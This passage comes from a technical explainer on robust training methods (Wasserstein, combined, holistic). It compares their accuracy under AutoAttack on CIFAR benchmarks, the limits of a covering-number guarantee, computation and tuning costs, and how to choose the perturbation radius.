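The lead in final accuracy also shrinks under stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack, which runs four attacks, the combined method scored 44.1% on CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein method 42.8%, and holistic robust training 42.0%. Holistic robust training was the weakest of the four methods on CIFAR-100.

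Liu, Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee like the one for smoothed sets, but it can't explain these results. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and γ = 0.1, their bound is informative only if about 900 small balls cover all possible images. They argue that the number of balls is manageable because natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, but CIFAR-10 still has an estimated 26 or so dimensions, and cutting each of 26 dimensions in half already produces 67 million pieces.

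### The cost of a second radius

Combining reweighting and moving adds little computation for image classifiers, because the weights are quick to find once the perturbed images exist, but it can add more in other problems. On a power network with 118 nodes, the problem took 3,626 seconds to solve with Shen and colleagues' combined set, compared with 1,309 seconds with the Wasserstein set.

Tuning is usually the greater burden. Trying five values of each radius takes 25 training runs instead of five, and holistic robustness adds a third parameter. The settings also affect performance. When Liu, Wang and colleagues raised γ from 0 to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, overfitting decreased, but accuracy on clean images fell from 84.8% to 80.4%. They chose 0.1 after comparing results on test images, so a modeller with new data would have to repeat the search on a separate validation set.

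Bennouna and Van Parys report that the search can be worthwhile. In a portfolio problem with real stock prices, their method balanced risk and return better than four alternatives, including Wasserstein and KL sets, even when every method could try the same number of settings.

The modeller can use held-out examples from the same source to check whether r allows enough for sampling error, but not to estimate how far future inputs will move. A search that scores models only on unperturbed examples will tend to choose an ε close to zero, so the modeller has to choose ε from knowledge of the expected shift, such as the precision of a sensor, or validate on examples that have already shifted.
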